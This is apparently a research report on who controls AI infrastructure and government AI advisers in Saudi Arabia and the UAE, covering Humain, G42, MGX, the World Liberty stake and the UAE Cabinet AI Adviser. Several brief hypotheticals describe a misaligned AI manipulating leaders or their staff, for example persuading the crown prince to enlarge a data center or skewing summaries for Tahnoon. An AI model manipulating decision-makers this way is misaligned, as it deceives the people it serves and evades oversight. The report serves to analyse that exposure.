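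Humain looks more like a merger of the state's existing AI units than a start-up. PIF moved its older Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence into Humain in 2025, as Wamda (2025) reported. Amin came from Aramco Digital, the state oil company's technology subsidiary, according to the Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*. MEA Tech Watch's *Former Rakuten CEO Tareq Amin Leads Saudi AI Infrastructure Firm Humain* lists a technology chief from the government's National Center for AI among the executives. These units now share a chairman, whereas before 2025 they could have competed or given different advice.

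### Two shareholders, one owner

On November 1, 2026, Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain, leaving PIF with 51 percent. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing AI, computing and digital assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reports in *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) that both shareholders will oversee Humain's growth plans.

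Aramco is a weaker check on PIF in Humain than a 49 percent shareholder would be in an ordinary company. Such a shareholder can usually block changes to the company's charter, and it has its own managers who want to know where the money went. Aramco's managers are among the most capable in the kingdom, but its chairman, Yasir al-Rumayyan, also runs PIF. If the two shareholders disagreed about Humain, he would be on both sides, and the crown prince would settle the dispute.

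Private investors owned about 2.5 percent of Aramco after its 2024 share sale, and the state and PIF owned the rest. Private investors' indirect share of Humain is therefore only a little over 1 percent.

Humain's board follows the same pattern. In *Humain stock, careers, ownership, and investability*, Donovan Vanderbilt summarizes the company's leadership page, listing the crown prince as chairman and members connected to PIF, Aramco, the economy and communications ministries, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, and Sanabil, a PIF-owned investment company. His site on Saudi economic policy is privately run, so the details deserve some caution. If he is right, every outside institution with a seat is part of the Saudi state.

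### From the crown prince to the company

In 2015 the government moved PIF from the finance ministry to the crown prince's Council of Economic and Development Affairs. Steinberg writes that ministers sit on both the council and PIF's ten-member board, but that they were chosen more for their loyalty to the crown prince than for the ministries they led. He describes the fund as a structure parallel to the government, with large sums that one man can spend at his discretion.

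Suppose Humain's managers want several billion dollars for a new data center. Humain's board can approve the plan, PIF's board can approve the money, and the economic council can object if the plan conflicts with national policy. The crown prince chairs all three bodies and has the final say in each. As prime minister, he also leads the ministries that would supply the land and the power connection.

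People below the crown prince can still object. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that PIF's own screening panel had advised against putting $2 billion into a new investment firm owned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, citing inexperienced managers and high fees. Days later, PIF's board, chaired by the crown prince, overruled the panel. The fund's staff were willing to object in writing, as staff in many autocracies are not, but the board did not have to follow their advice.

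The crown prince's formal posts probably exaggerate how much he directs from day to day. Even with his taste for detail, he cannot run a government, chair a long list of boards and also make technical decisions such as which cooling systems to use. But even when he does no work as Humain's chairman, ministries and foreign companies know from his position that its requests are his. Amin and al-Rumayyan presumably make most of the decisions. An AI system that influenced al-Rumayyan's staff would have a route to Humain, PIF and Aramco, as long as the crown prince still trusted al-Rumayyan.

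### The Saudi Data and AI Authority

King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in 2019. It sets national strategy for data and AI, makes rules for how government bodies handle data, and runs central state databases through its National Information Center. It was the first body to enforce the personal data law that took effect in 2023. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, serves on the board of King Saud University with several cabinet ministers.

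SDAIA and Humain have a fairly clear division of labor in principle. SDAIA plans, regulates and looks after the government's data, while Humain builds and sells AI products. ALLaM's move from SDAIA to Humain fits this division. One would also expect SDAIA to have officials who could tell Humain that it was doing something unsafe or illegal.

But the crown prince also chairs SDAIA's board. An SDAIA official who thought Humain was misusing personal data would have to bring a case against a company chaired by the head of his own board. By Vanderbilt's account, SDAIA also has a seat on Humain's board. The communications ministry is in a similar position. In September 2026 it signed a partnership with Humain to develop AI infrastructure, look for investors and commission studies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure*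 (2026). Such arrangements are normal in a country that wants to build quickly, but they leave Saudi Arabia without an AI regulator that is independent of the company it would most need to regulate.

### What exists and what does not

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data center capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures cited by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. That total covers every operator in the country, and much of the capacity does ordinary work such as storing company files. A comparable figure for Humain alone is hard to find. The clearest example of working AI hardware among Humain's assets comes from Aramco, which had a data center with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Those chips run finished models and do not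 train new ones.

The main building site is at Oxagon, the industrial city of Neom, on the northwest coast. Humain plans 360 MW of capacity there and expects to open it in phases from the last quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it reached a preliminary agreement with its first customer for the site, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, which would take up to 50 MW (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). At least 310 MW still has no announced customer.

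A second project, in Riyadh, is not yet under construction. Humain invited bids in October for a 100 MW data center at a site called Al-Saad, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the building contract at about $1 billion.

On the day of the Nebius announcement, Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. The new plan covers 84 MW of computing, including 50 MW for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Adding this figure to the Neom and Riyadh figures could count some megawatts twice, because the Nvidia figure describes chips and the other two describe buildings.

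In September, Humain's targets were still 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock. Its November announcement with Aramco set a target of 3 GW by 2030. Aramco's assets may explain part of the increase, or Humain may have raised its ambitions. Three gigawatts is more than six times the whole country's capacity early this year, and Humain would have about four years to build it.

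### Where the money comes from

The Riyadh estimate comes to $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the buildings for 3 GW would cost about $30 billion, and the chips cost more than the buildings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a fully equipped gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, which implies at least $150 billion for Humain's target. Humain need not provide all of this money itself, because some customers will bring their own chips and it can borrow against long contracts. Still, PIF has already invested most of its roughly $900 billion in assets in other things.

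PIF has also told the companies it owns to ask it for less money. Kurt Davis of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that Humain's plan to sell shares was "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". Amin wants to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and has begun to assemble a team to prepare. Humain also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers from Saudi and foreign investors.

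However, the largest sums secured since then have come from the state. Aramco's $2.6 billion is oil money. In the next deal, in November, Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund to pay for chips, substations and grid connections. The economy minister chairs that fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The fund belongs to the National Development Fund, which the crown prince chairs. The loans are the first under a program announced in January that could provide up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW.

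Steinberg describes an earlier deal of this kind. When the crown prince needed cash for PIF in 2019, the government had Aramco buy PIF's 70 percent stake in the chemical company SABIC for just under $70 billion. No outsider had to agree that the price was sensible. Such transfers can keep a favored project going for years, and they delay the point at which someone risking their own money asks whether it will make a profit.

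If the $2.5 billion fund reaches its target, the three sources will total a little under $6 billion, enough to equip about 115 MW at Huang's lower figure. PIF has put in more, but Vanderbilt found no published accounts showing how much. Humain may have much larger financing on the way, but I think the 3 GW target, or at least its 2030 date, is more likely an aspiration.

### What the ruler cannot order

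Neom is an example of the crown prince's plans exceeding his resources. Its planners wanted homes for 1.5 million people by 2030 but have cut this to fewer than 300,000. They expect to finish 2.4 kilometers of The Line, a mirrored city meant to be 170 kilometers long. Steinberg attributes the cuts mainly to cost. There is no sign that a minister or another prince forced them. The crown prince started the project because he wanted it, and much of the money had been spent before the planners scaled it back.

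Humain faces the same limits and some new ones. Apartments in the desert need only Saudi land, imported labor and cash, but a data center also needs customers who trust the site with their work and advanced chips, which Saudi Arabia cannot make and cannot get without Washington's permission. The crown prince can order construction at Oxagon but cannot force Nebius to turn its preliminary agreement into a contract. The war between the United States and Iran has given customers another reason to hesitate, although Humain says its timetable has not changed.

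Outside customers and lenders can insist on terms for their own projects and can walk away. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would also help Humain keep its access to American chips, so the crown prince has some reason to keep them content. But none of them can dismiss him as chairman or see what advice he receives. If a misaligned AI persuaded him to triple the size of a data center, a bank might refuse to finance it because demand was too low, even without knowing why he had asked. He could then turn to the National Infrastructure Fund instead.

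A listing in New York would go further, mainly because Humain would have to publish audited accounts, name its main risks and disclose its dealings with other state companies. The crown prince has faced this choice before, with Aramco. The sale that his father reportedly called off in 2018 was to cover up to 5 percent of the company and raise more than $100 billion. The crown prince valued Aramco at $2 trillion, while international banks valued it at between $1.1 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Steinberg thinks that disagreement and the disclosure required for a public offering were probably the main reasons for the halt. In 2019 the state raised about $26 billion by selling less than 2 percent, only on the Saudi exchange, where the rules were looser.

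Humain is less able to repeat this, because it cannot fund itself from oil income and its suppliers are American. If it lists abroad, the new shareholders would almost certainly hold too few votes to overrule PIF. But they would pay analysts to look for bad news about Humain, and those analysts' jobs would not depend on its chairman.

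## What is the UAE building, and who directs it?

The UAE's largest AI projects belong to Abu Dhabi, and President Mohamed bin Zayed has put most of them under his brother Tahnoon. Tahnoon is also national security adviser and oversees one of the world's largest investment funds. Among Gulf royals, probably only Mohammed bin Salman directs more of a state's AI business. But the president actively rules and can take posts away from Tahnoon, who lost control of another large fund to the president's son in January 2026.

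### A few men on many boards

G42, founded in 2018, is the company at the center of the program. It builds data centers through its subsidiary Khazna, rents out computing power through another subsidiary, Core42, and has businesses in health care and satellites. G42 is private and does not publish a full list of its owners. Its shareholders include Microsoft and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds.

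In January 2024 Mohamed bin Zayed, as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to set the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Two months later the council launched MGX, an AI investment company, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Tahnoon became chairman of both the council and MGX.

| Institution | What it does | Who leads it |
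|---|---|---|
| AI and Advanced Technology Council | Sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy | Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman |
| G42 | Builds data centers and sells AI services | Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman; Peng Xiao, chief executive |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies and data centers | Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman; Khaldoon al-Mubarak, vice-chairman |
| Mubadala | Invests state money in many industries | Mansour bin Zayed, chairman; Khaldoon al-Mubarak, chief executive |
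| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Does research for the state, including on AI models | Faisal al-Bannai, head of its parent council |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | Trains AI researchers and builds models | Khaldoon al-Mubarak, chairman of the trustees |

In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs the AI regulator, the main AI company and the fund that pays for it. Tahnoon holds almost the same combination of posts in Abu Dhabi. Because he chairs both the council and G42, council staff who thought G42 was building something unwise would have to raise it with the company's own chairman.

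The other institutions are less closely tied to Tahnoon. Mansour, another of the president's full brothers, chairs Mubadala, which manages more than $300 billion. As a shareholder in G42 and a founder of MGX, Mubadala has its own reasons to look at their accounts. But its chief executive, al-Mubarak, is also Tahnoon's deputy at MGX. Al-Mubarak is not a royal, but he has worked closely with Mohamed bin Zayed for about two decades, so he may be one of the few people who could tell the president that something was wrong at MGX, if he was willing to question decisions he had helped to make.

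Al-Bannai, who advises the president on technology, founded the Emirati cybersecurity company DarkMatter, which hired former American intelligence officers. Peng Xiao ran a DarkMatter subsidiary before he joined G42. The heads of Abu Dhabi's state laboratory and its main AI company therefore both came from DarkMatter's business. But TII and MBZUAI employ researchers who understand AI systems and do not work for G42, and TII's Falcon models compete with those that G42 has helped to build. The president could therefore get a second opinion on a G42 system from researchers in Abu Dhabi.

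### What Tahnoon controls

Tahnoon became national security adviser in 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He was still national security adviser in September 2026 and controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He has also been in charge of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority since 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's crypto venture, WSJ says* (February 2026). The fund has about $1 trillion and invests mostly abroad.

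The evidence for his other two AI posts is older. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) quoted him as chairman of the AI council in May 2025, and he has chaired MGX since its launch in 2024.

Tahnoon also has very large private business interests. His family firm, Royal Group, controls International Holding Company, which he chairs and which is the most valuable company on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. He has also chaired First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest bank. Few wealthy people who sit on company boards or advise governments also supervise an intelligence service, as he does.

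Tahnoon no longer controls ADQ, a fund that owned much of Abu Dhabi's infrastructure, including most of TAQA, the emirate's main power and water company. In January 2026 the emirate merged ADQ into L'imad, a newer fund chaired by his nephew Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Data centers need a great deal of electricity, so Tahnoon's projects now depend on companies in Khaled's portfolio.

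The transfer suggests that Tahnoon holds his posts at the president's discretion, and that the president could presumably take back the AI companies too if he came to distrust the advice behind them. It also moved assets from the president's brother to the president's son, which can be read as continuing the narrowing of the ruling group that Diwan expects across the Gulf. Nobody outside the family knows whether Tahnoon objected.

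An AI system that advised Tahnoon could influence investments, contracts and security advice through one man. Suppose a system that summarized reports for him made a foreign technology company look more promising than it was. He could have MGX buy shares in the company and G42 sign a contract with it, and in his security role he could tell the president that the partnership was safe. In many governments, those steps would involve several officials who did not owe their posts to the same man. The president could still refuse, but he would be relying on his brother's judgment about both the investment and the risk.

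### From Huawei to Microsoft

G42's early partners included several Chinese companies. In 2020 it set up a large COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with the genetics company BGI, and it ran trials of a vaccine from the state-owned company Sinopharm. It used equipment from the telecommunications company Huawei, and one of its funds bought shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

American officials worried that this might let advanced American chips end up in China, or let Chinese engineers learn about American technology by working on the same systems. A Chinese customer could also rent time on the chips over the internet while they stayed in Abu Dhabi. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's links to Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Two months later the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked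 the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied wrongdoing. A letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) mentions "reports alleging concerning ties" but gives no new evidence of those ties.

By then G42 was already shifting from Chinese to American partners. In 2023 it ordered a chain of supercomputers from the American company Cerebras and formed a partnership with OpenAI. In December Xiao told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It sold its shares in Chinese companies early in 2024. According to press reports, however, Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund manager that Tahnoon also oversees, took over the fund that had invested in them, so Tahnoon's break with China was less complete than G42's.

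Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration had spent months negotiating the terms. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and, the *New York Times* reported, to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The two companies also signed what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement, a binding contract they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. It committed them to rules on security, responsible use of AI and checking who their customers were. They did not publish the text at the time, and members of Congress complained that they could not tell how anyone would enforce it.

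The deal gave G42 a large outside shareholder, Microsoft, with a board seat and technical staff who can assess G42's work. Humain has no such shareholder. Microsoft could notice if G42 started to behave strangely, and a threat to withdraw its cloud services would be serious, but it could not dismiss Tahnoon. It also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with him. In November 2025, Microsoft said its past and planned investment in the UAE would total about $15 billion by the end of the decade.

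G42 took only a few months to decide to change suppliers. Britain, by comparison, ordered its phone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks and gave them until 2027. The cases are not equivalent, since G42 is one company and Britain has several national networks. But G42's owner did not have to consult a parliament or fight rival companies in court. That freedom let him give in quickly to a reasonable American demand, and it would also let him act quickly on bad advice.

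### The campus

Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed presented the plan for a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. It would cover 10 square miles and have 5 GW of capacity, more than ten times the total for Saudi Arabia's data centers in early 2026. According to the Department of Commerce, G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The two governments would reserve the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, who could serve nearly half the world's population from there with little delay.

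Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within that campus. It is named after Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build data centers in the United States. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that G42 is building the Emirati cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and that Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank are also involved.

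Ownership of the cluster is therefore complicated. G42 leads the project and supplies the buildings, while Abu Dhabi controls the land and power. OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster, and most of the users will probably be their customers. It is unclear from the public announcements who will own each batch of chips. Emirati organizations will be customers too. According to Reuters, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and company to the most advanced AI models. G42 may therefore end up providing the buildings for companies whose models advise its own government.

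Reuters puts the cost of the cluster at $30 billion. That is well below Huang's minimum of $50 billion per gigawatt, so the figure may leave out some of the chips. At his rate, the whole campus would cost at least $250 billion. Abu Dhabi can raise this much money more easily than Saudi Arabia, because the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority alone is larger than the Saudi fund and holds much of its money in shares and bonds that it can sell. American tenants would presumably pay for part of the campus.

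Electricity may be harder to find than money. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is roughly what Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power station, supplies today. The plan is to combine nuclear, solar and gas power.

Public sources do not confirm that any of the campus was running by late 2026. G42 had promised the first 200 MW before the end of the year, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the whole planned campus. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated that schedule in June. EconoTimes noted in late October that G42 still had not named a date. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year".

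The UAE has other working AI hardware. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had chips there equivalent to about 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and permission to bring in many more. Khazna also runs ordinary data centers across the country. The UAE is ahead of Saudi Arabia, but by much less than the two countries' plans suggest.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has complicated those plans. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

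Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some protection against air attack. The rest would probably become a network of sites around the country, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, perhaps inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details, which does not contradict the report.

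A dispersed campus could also spread authority over the project a little more widely. The UAE's mountains are mainly in the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, and Abu Dhabi would need their rulers' cooperation to build there. The rulers are unlikely to refuse, since their emirates are much poorer than Abu Dhabi and depend on federal money. Still, more people outside Tahnoon's circle would know what he was building.

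### The stake in World Liberty Financial

In 2024 Donald Trump, his sons and the family of his friend Steve Witkoff founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump returned to office, a firm called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the deal a year later and reported that Tahnoon had backed the buyer. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the transaction to Weiss (2026) for *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*. The two men who signed for the buyer also held top posts at G42.

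The first payment was $250 million. According to the *Journal*, as cited in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), $187 million of it went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs. By then, Trump had chosen Steve Witkoff as envoy to the Middle East.

A second deal followed in the spring, when MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty had just launched. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer keeps the buyer's dollars in reserve and earns interest on them. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million for each year the tokens stayed in circulation. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, but then World Liberty would have earned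 nothing.

Over the same period, the UAE got much of what it wanted from Washington:

- In May 2025 the two governments announced the campus and a framework for access to advanced chips.
- In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42.
- In July 2026 it eased export controls on the UAE as a whole. G42 and Core42 became the only Emirati companies on its list for AI chips without a license, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. One sentence of the same rule promised MGX a favorable review of its applications, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported.

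World Liberty's spokesperson called any claim that the sale had to do with chips "100% false" and objected that nobody would hold another private American company to such a standard. The White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reported that Trump said "I don't know about it" and that his sons were handling the business. In November, after months of criticism, he defended keeping his own stake in the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

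Public evidence shows that the sale took place and that companies under Tahnoon later received valuable permissions from a government whose president had a financial interest in World Liberty. No public evidence shows that the payments influenced any of those permissions, including the chip approvals, or that Tahnoon asked for anything in return. The *New York Times* examined the stablecoin deal and the chip agreement in September 2025, before the 49 percent stake was public, and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one for the other.

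The approvals also have other possible explanations. G42 had been working toward American chips since the Biden administration, and it had given up Chinese suppliers to get them. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain on the same day, although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a similar stake in World Liberty. That comparison weakens the case for a link only somewhat, because the Trump family has other business interests in Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the 2026 rule by citing the UAE's status as a defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

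A war could easily explain better treatment for an ally, but it explains the sentence about MGX less well, since most Emirati companies got no such promise. MGX's large investments in American AI might be enough to explain the promise, but MGX also chose to pay Binance in the Trump family's stablecoin. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

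In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty over the Emirati deals, according to Henderson's *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (2026). World Liberty says it follows all US laws. On December 4 four House Democrats asked regulators to investigate the company and delay its bank charter application. Their letter was mainly about a recent fall in the company's tokens but also raised its ties to the UAE, according to CoinLab's *House Democrats urge OCC to hold World Liberty's bank charter* (2026).

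The lawsuit depends partly on whose money it was. The US Constitution forbids federal officials to accept payments from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. World Liberty can describe the sale as ordinary business with a rich foreigner if Tahnoon was investing his own fortune, but the sale looks like a payment from a foreign government if he was acting for Abu Dhabi. The facts fit both descriptions, because Tahnoon advises the UAE's president on security, runs a state fund and controls G42, and he had G42 executives sign what may have been a personal investment.

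Even if the deal was innocent, it bears on the UAE's exposure to capture by AI. An AI system that Tahnoon's private office used to choose investments would have no official role, so government rules on AI advisers might not apply to it, but its recommendations could still affect the UAE's relations with Washington. Anyone investigating whether AI had influenced Emirati policy would have to examine his companies as well as his government offices, and those companies have little obligation to disclose how they make decisions.

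## Where does AI already advise Gulf governments?

The UAE's federal Cabinet approved an official AI adviser in September 2026. By the government's account, the system studies the policies and laws that come before ministers, recommends action on them and checks whether ministries carry out the decisions. But Emirati officials have announced much more AI than they have shown in use, and the clearest working example is a more modest system that helps check food imports in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has used AI to analyze government data for years, though its best-known systems do not advise the crown prince directly.

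### From lawmaking to the boardroom

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The Dubai Media Office, which publishes the prime minister's announcements, said the new office would bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services. *UAE Cabinet approves AI-powered legislative system* reported that the system would also follow legal changes abroad and look for gaps in Emirati law.

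If Singapore changed its rules on self-driving cars, the UAE's AI system might notice, find the Emirati laws on the same subject and suggest an amendment. The *Financial Times* reported that the government expected AI to speed up lawmaking by 70 percent. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the newspaper that the UAE seemed to want AI as a kind of co-legislator. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, warned that the models still made things up.

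Two months later, Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced a larger role for AI. From January 2026, a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyze decisions as members made them and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*.

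The idea had a precedent in business. In early 2024 Tahnoon bin Zayed's International Holding Company made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board, though it is hard to know how much of that was publicity. Middle East AI News reported that the government's plan followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings, but it is hard to judge that success without knowing what the testers measured. The 2025 announcement is evidence of a plan, but it does not establish that any board consulted the system in January or that a chairman has ever changed a decision because of it.

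### Half the government in two years

On April 23, 2026, Mohammed bin Rashid announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The aim, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, was "autonomous execution and decision-making". He called AI an executive partner of the government and said it could already run a series of actions without human intervention. Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother, oversees the project, and Mohammad al-Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce carrying it out.

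The prime minister also promised to judge ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopted the technology and how well they mastered it. This probably speeds up the work, but it gives ministries a reason to exaggerate their progress. In May the Cabinet told each minister to lead a team that would convert at least half of the ministry's services and operations. These teams also set the targets and choose the indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also chose the first services to convert and approved a program to train 80,000 employees, from ministers to new recruits.

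The announced "half" is hard to measure. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported that federal bodies offered 1,633 digital services over the past year, so half would be about 800. But a ministry could count automatically answering a question about visas and deciding a visa application as one service each, even though only the decision would give an AI system any real authority.

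Soon after the April announcement, the government adapted the Ministerial Development Council to the project, renaming it the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Mansour as chairman. The council reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal bodies and sends recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. It also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government.

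A new law therefore passes through Mansour's council before it reaches the Cabinet. The 2025 plan was for the National AI System to advise both bodies. If it does, an error in its advice could lead both to make the same mistake about a law.

In June 2026 the UAE's prime minister approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority under Omar al-Olama, the minister of state for AI. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority both builds AI systems and regulates them. It develops and operates data platforms that support government decisions, sets standards for AI, and makes sure that federal bodies follow those standards. It took over the work of three older offices, including the UAE Data Office, which the government had created in 2021 to enforce its personal data law.

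SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, has a similar mix of duties. The Emirati authority's chairman is a minister rather than the country's ruler, which is a small advantage. But the Emirati authority answers directly to the Cabinet, so if al-Olama's staff found a serious fault in the Cabinet's own AI adviser, they would have to report it to the people who had approved the system and were using it.

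### The Cabinet AI Adviser

The UAE Cabinet approved the launch and use of the Cabinet AI Adviser, a set of 32 AI assistants, on September 2, 2026. According to 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), which cites the state news agency WAM for the official details, the assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal before the Cabinet. They also compare it with best practice in other countries and the results there, and take the UAE's national priorities into account. The National (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past Cabinet decisions.

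The adviser then makes recommendations to ministers. The prime minister said it would also work with them 24 hours a day to follow up on decisions, according to the Dubai Media Office.

For a proposed tax on plastic bottles, one assistant might estimate the revenue, another might estimate the cost to poorer families, and a third might look at what happened to waste in countries with a similar tax. The Cabinet would then receive a recommendation. If ministers approved the tax, the system might check with the finance ministry every few weeks on whether it had begun collecting it.

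The government has not published how the assistants divide their work. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert whom 24.ae interviewed, thought they could specialize by subject and work at the same time, whereas a file normally passes from one team of officials to the next. That would save time, but it could also mean that fewer officials read the file and have a chance to spot a mistake. Having 32 assistants does not guarantee a range of opinion either, because assistants that run on the same model may all make the same error.

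The adviser works from approved inputs and sources. This should protect it from some of the unreliable material on the open internet, but whoever approves the sources has a lot of influence over its conclusions.

Tracking whether ministries carry out decisions may matter as much as giving advice, because it also produces evidence about ministers. Gunitsky and Schneier expected autocrats to use AI both to watch officials and to do the officials' work, and the Cabinet AI Adviser could do a little of each. There is no evidence that the prime minister uses it to rank his ministers, though he has said he will judge them on how they use AI.

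The UAE Cabinet handles a good deal of ordinary government business. At the meeting that approved the AI adviser, ministers also adopted a national ecotourism policy and reviewed a plan against desertification. Abu Dhabi's ruling family makes most of the largest decisions about oil money, defense and foreign policy, and the official descriptions of the adviser don't indicate that it has access to those decisions.

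Mansour connects the two levels because he heads the presidential court, chairs the ministerial council and oversees the agentic AI project. If official AI advice reaches the president at all, Mansour's office is a likely route. The president would then probably hear it as his brother's opinion and might not know that an AI system had contributed.

### Who makes the decision?

At the September meeting the Cabinet also approved a rule for issuing its own decisions. 24.ae describes a governance framework that uses agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Adviser and is meant to keep government work going and make decisions quickly. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Cabinet Launches AI Advisor System With 32 Specialised Agents* gives a similar description in English.

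These descriptions don't make clear what the AI does when a decision is made. It might only prepare the papers so that ministers can approve urgent matters between meetings, which would fit the prime minister's remark that the government never stops and that its decisions are continuous. Or it might settle routine matters by itself and tell ministers afterward, which would fit the talk in April of autonomous decision-making. The first seems more likely, since the government calls the system an adviser and has emphasized its recommendations. The difference matters a great deal, and publishing a single paragraph of the rule would probably settle the question.

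People outside the Cabinet have given the clearest assurances that humans will make the decisions. Abdelnour told 24.ae that the system's quick analysis does not give it authority over sovereign decisions. In his view, people are still responsible for checking the inputs, weighing political and moral questions and answering for the result.

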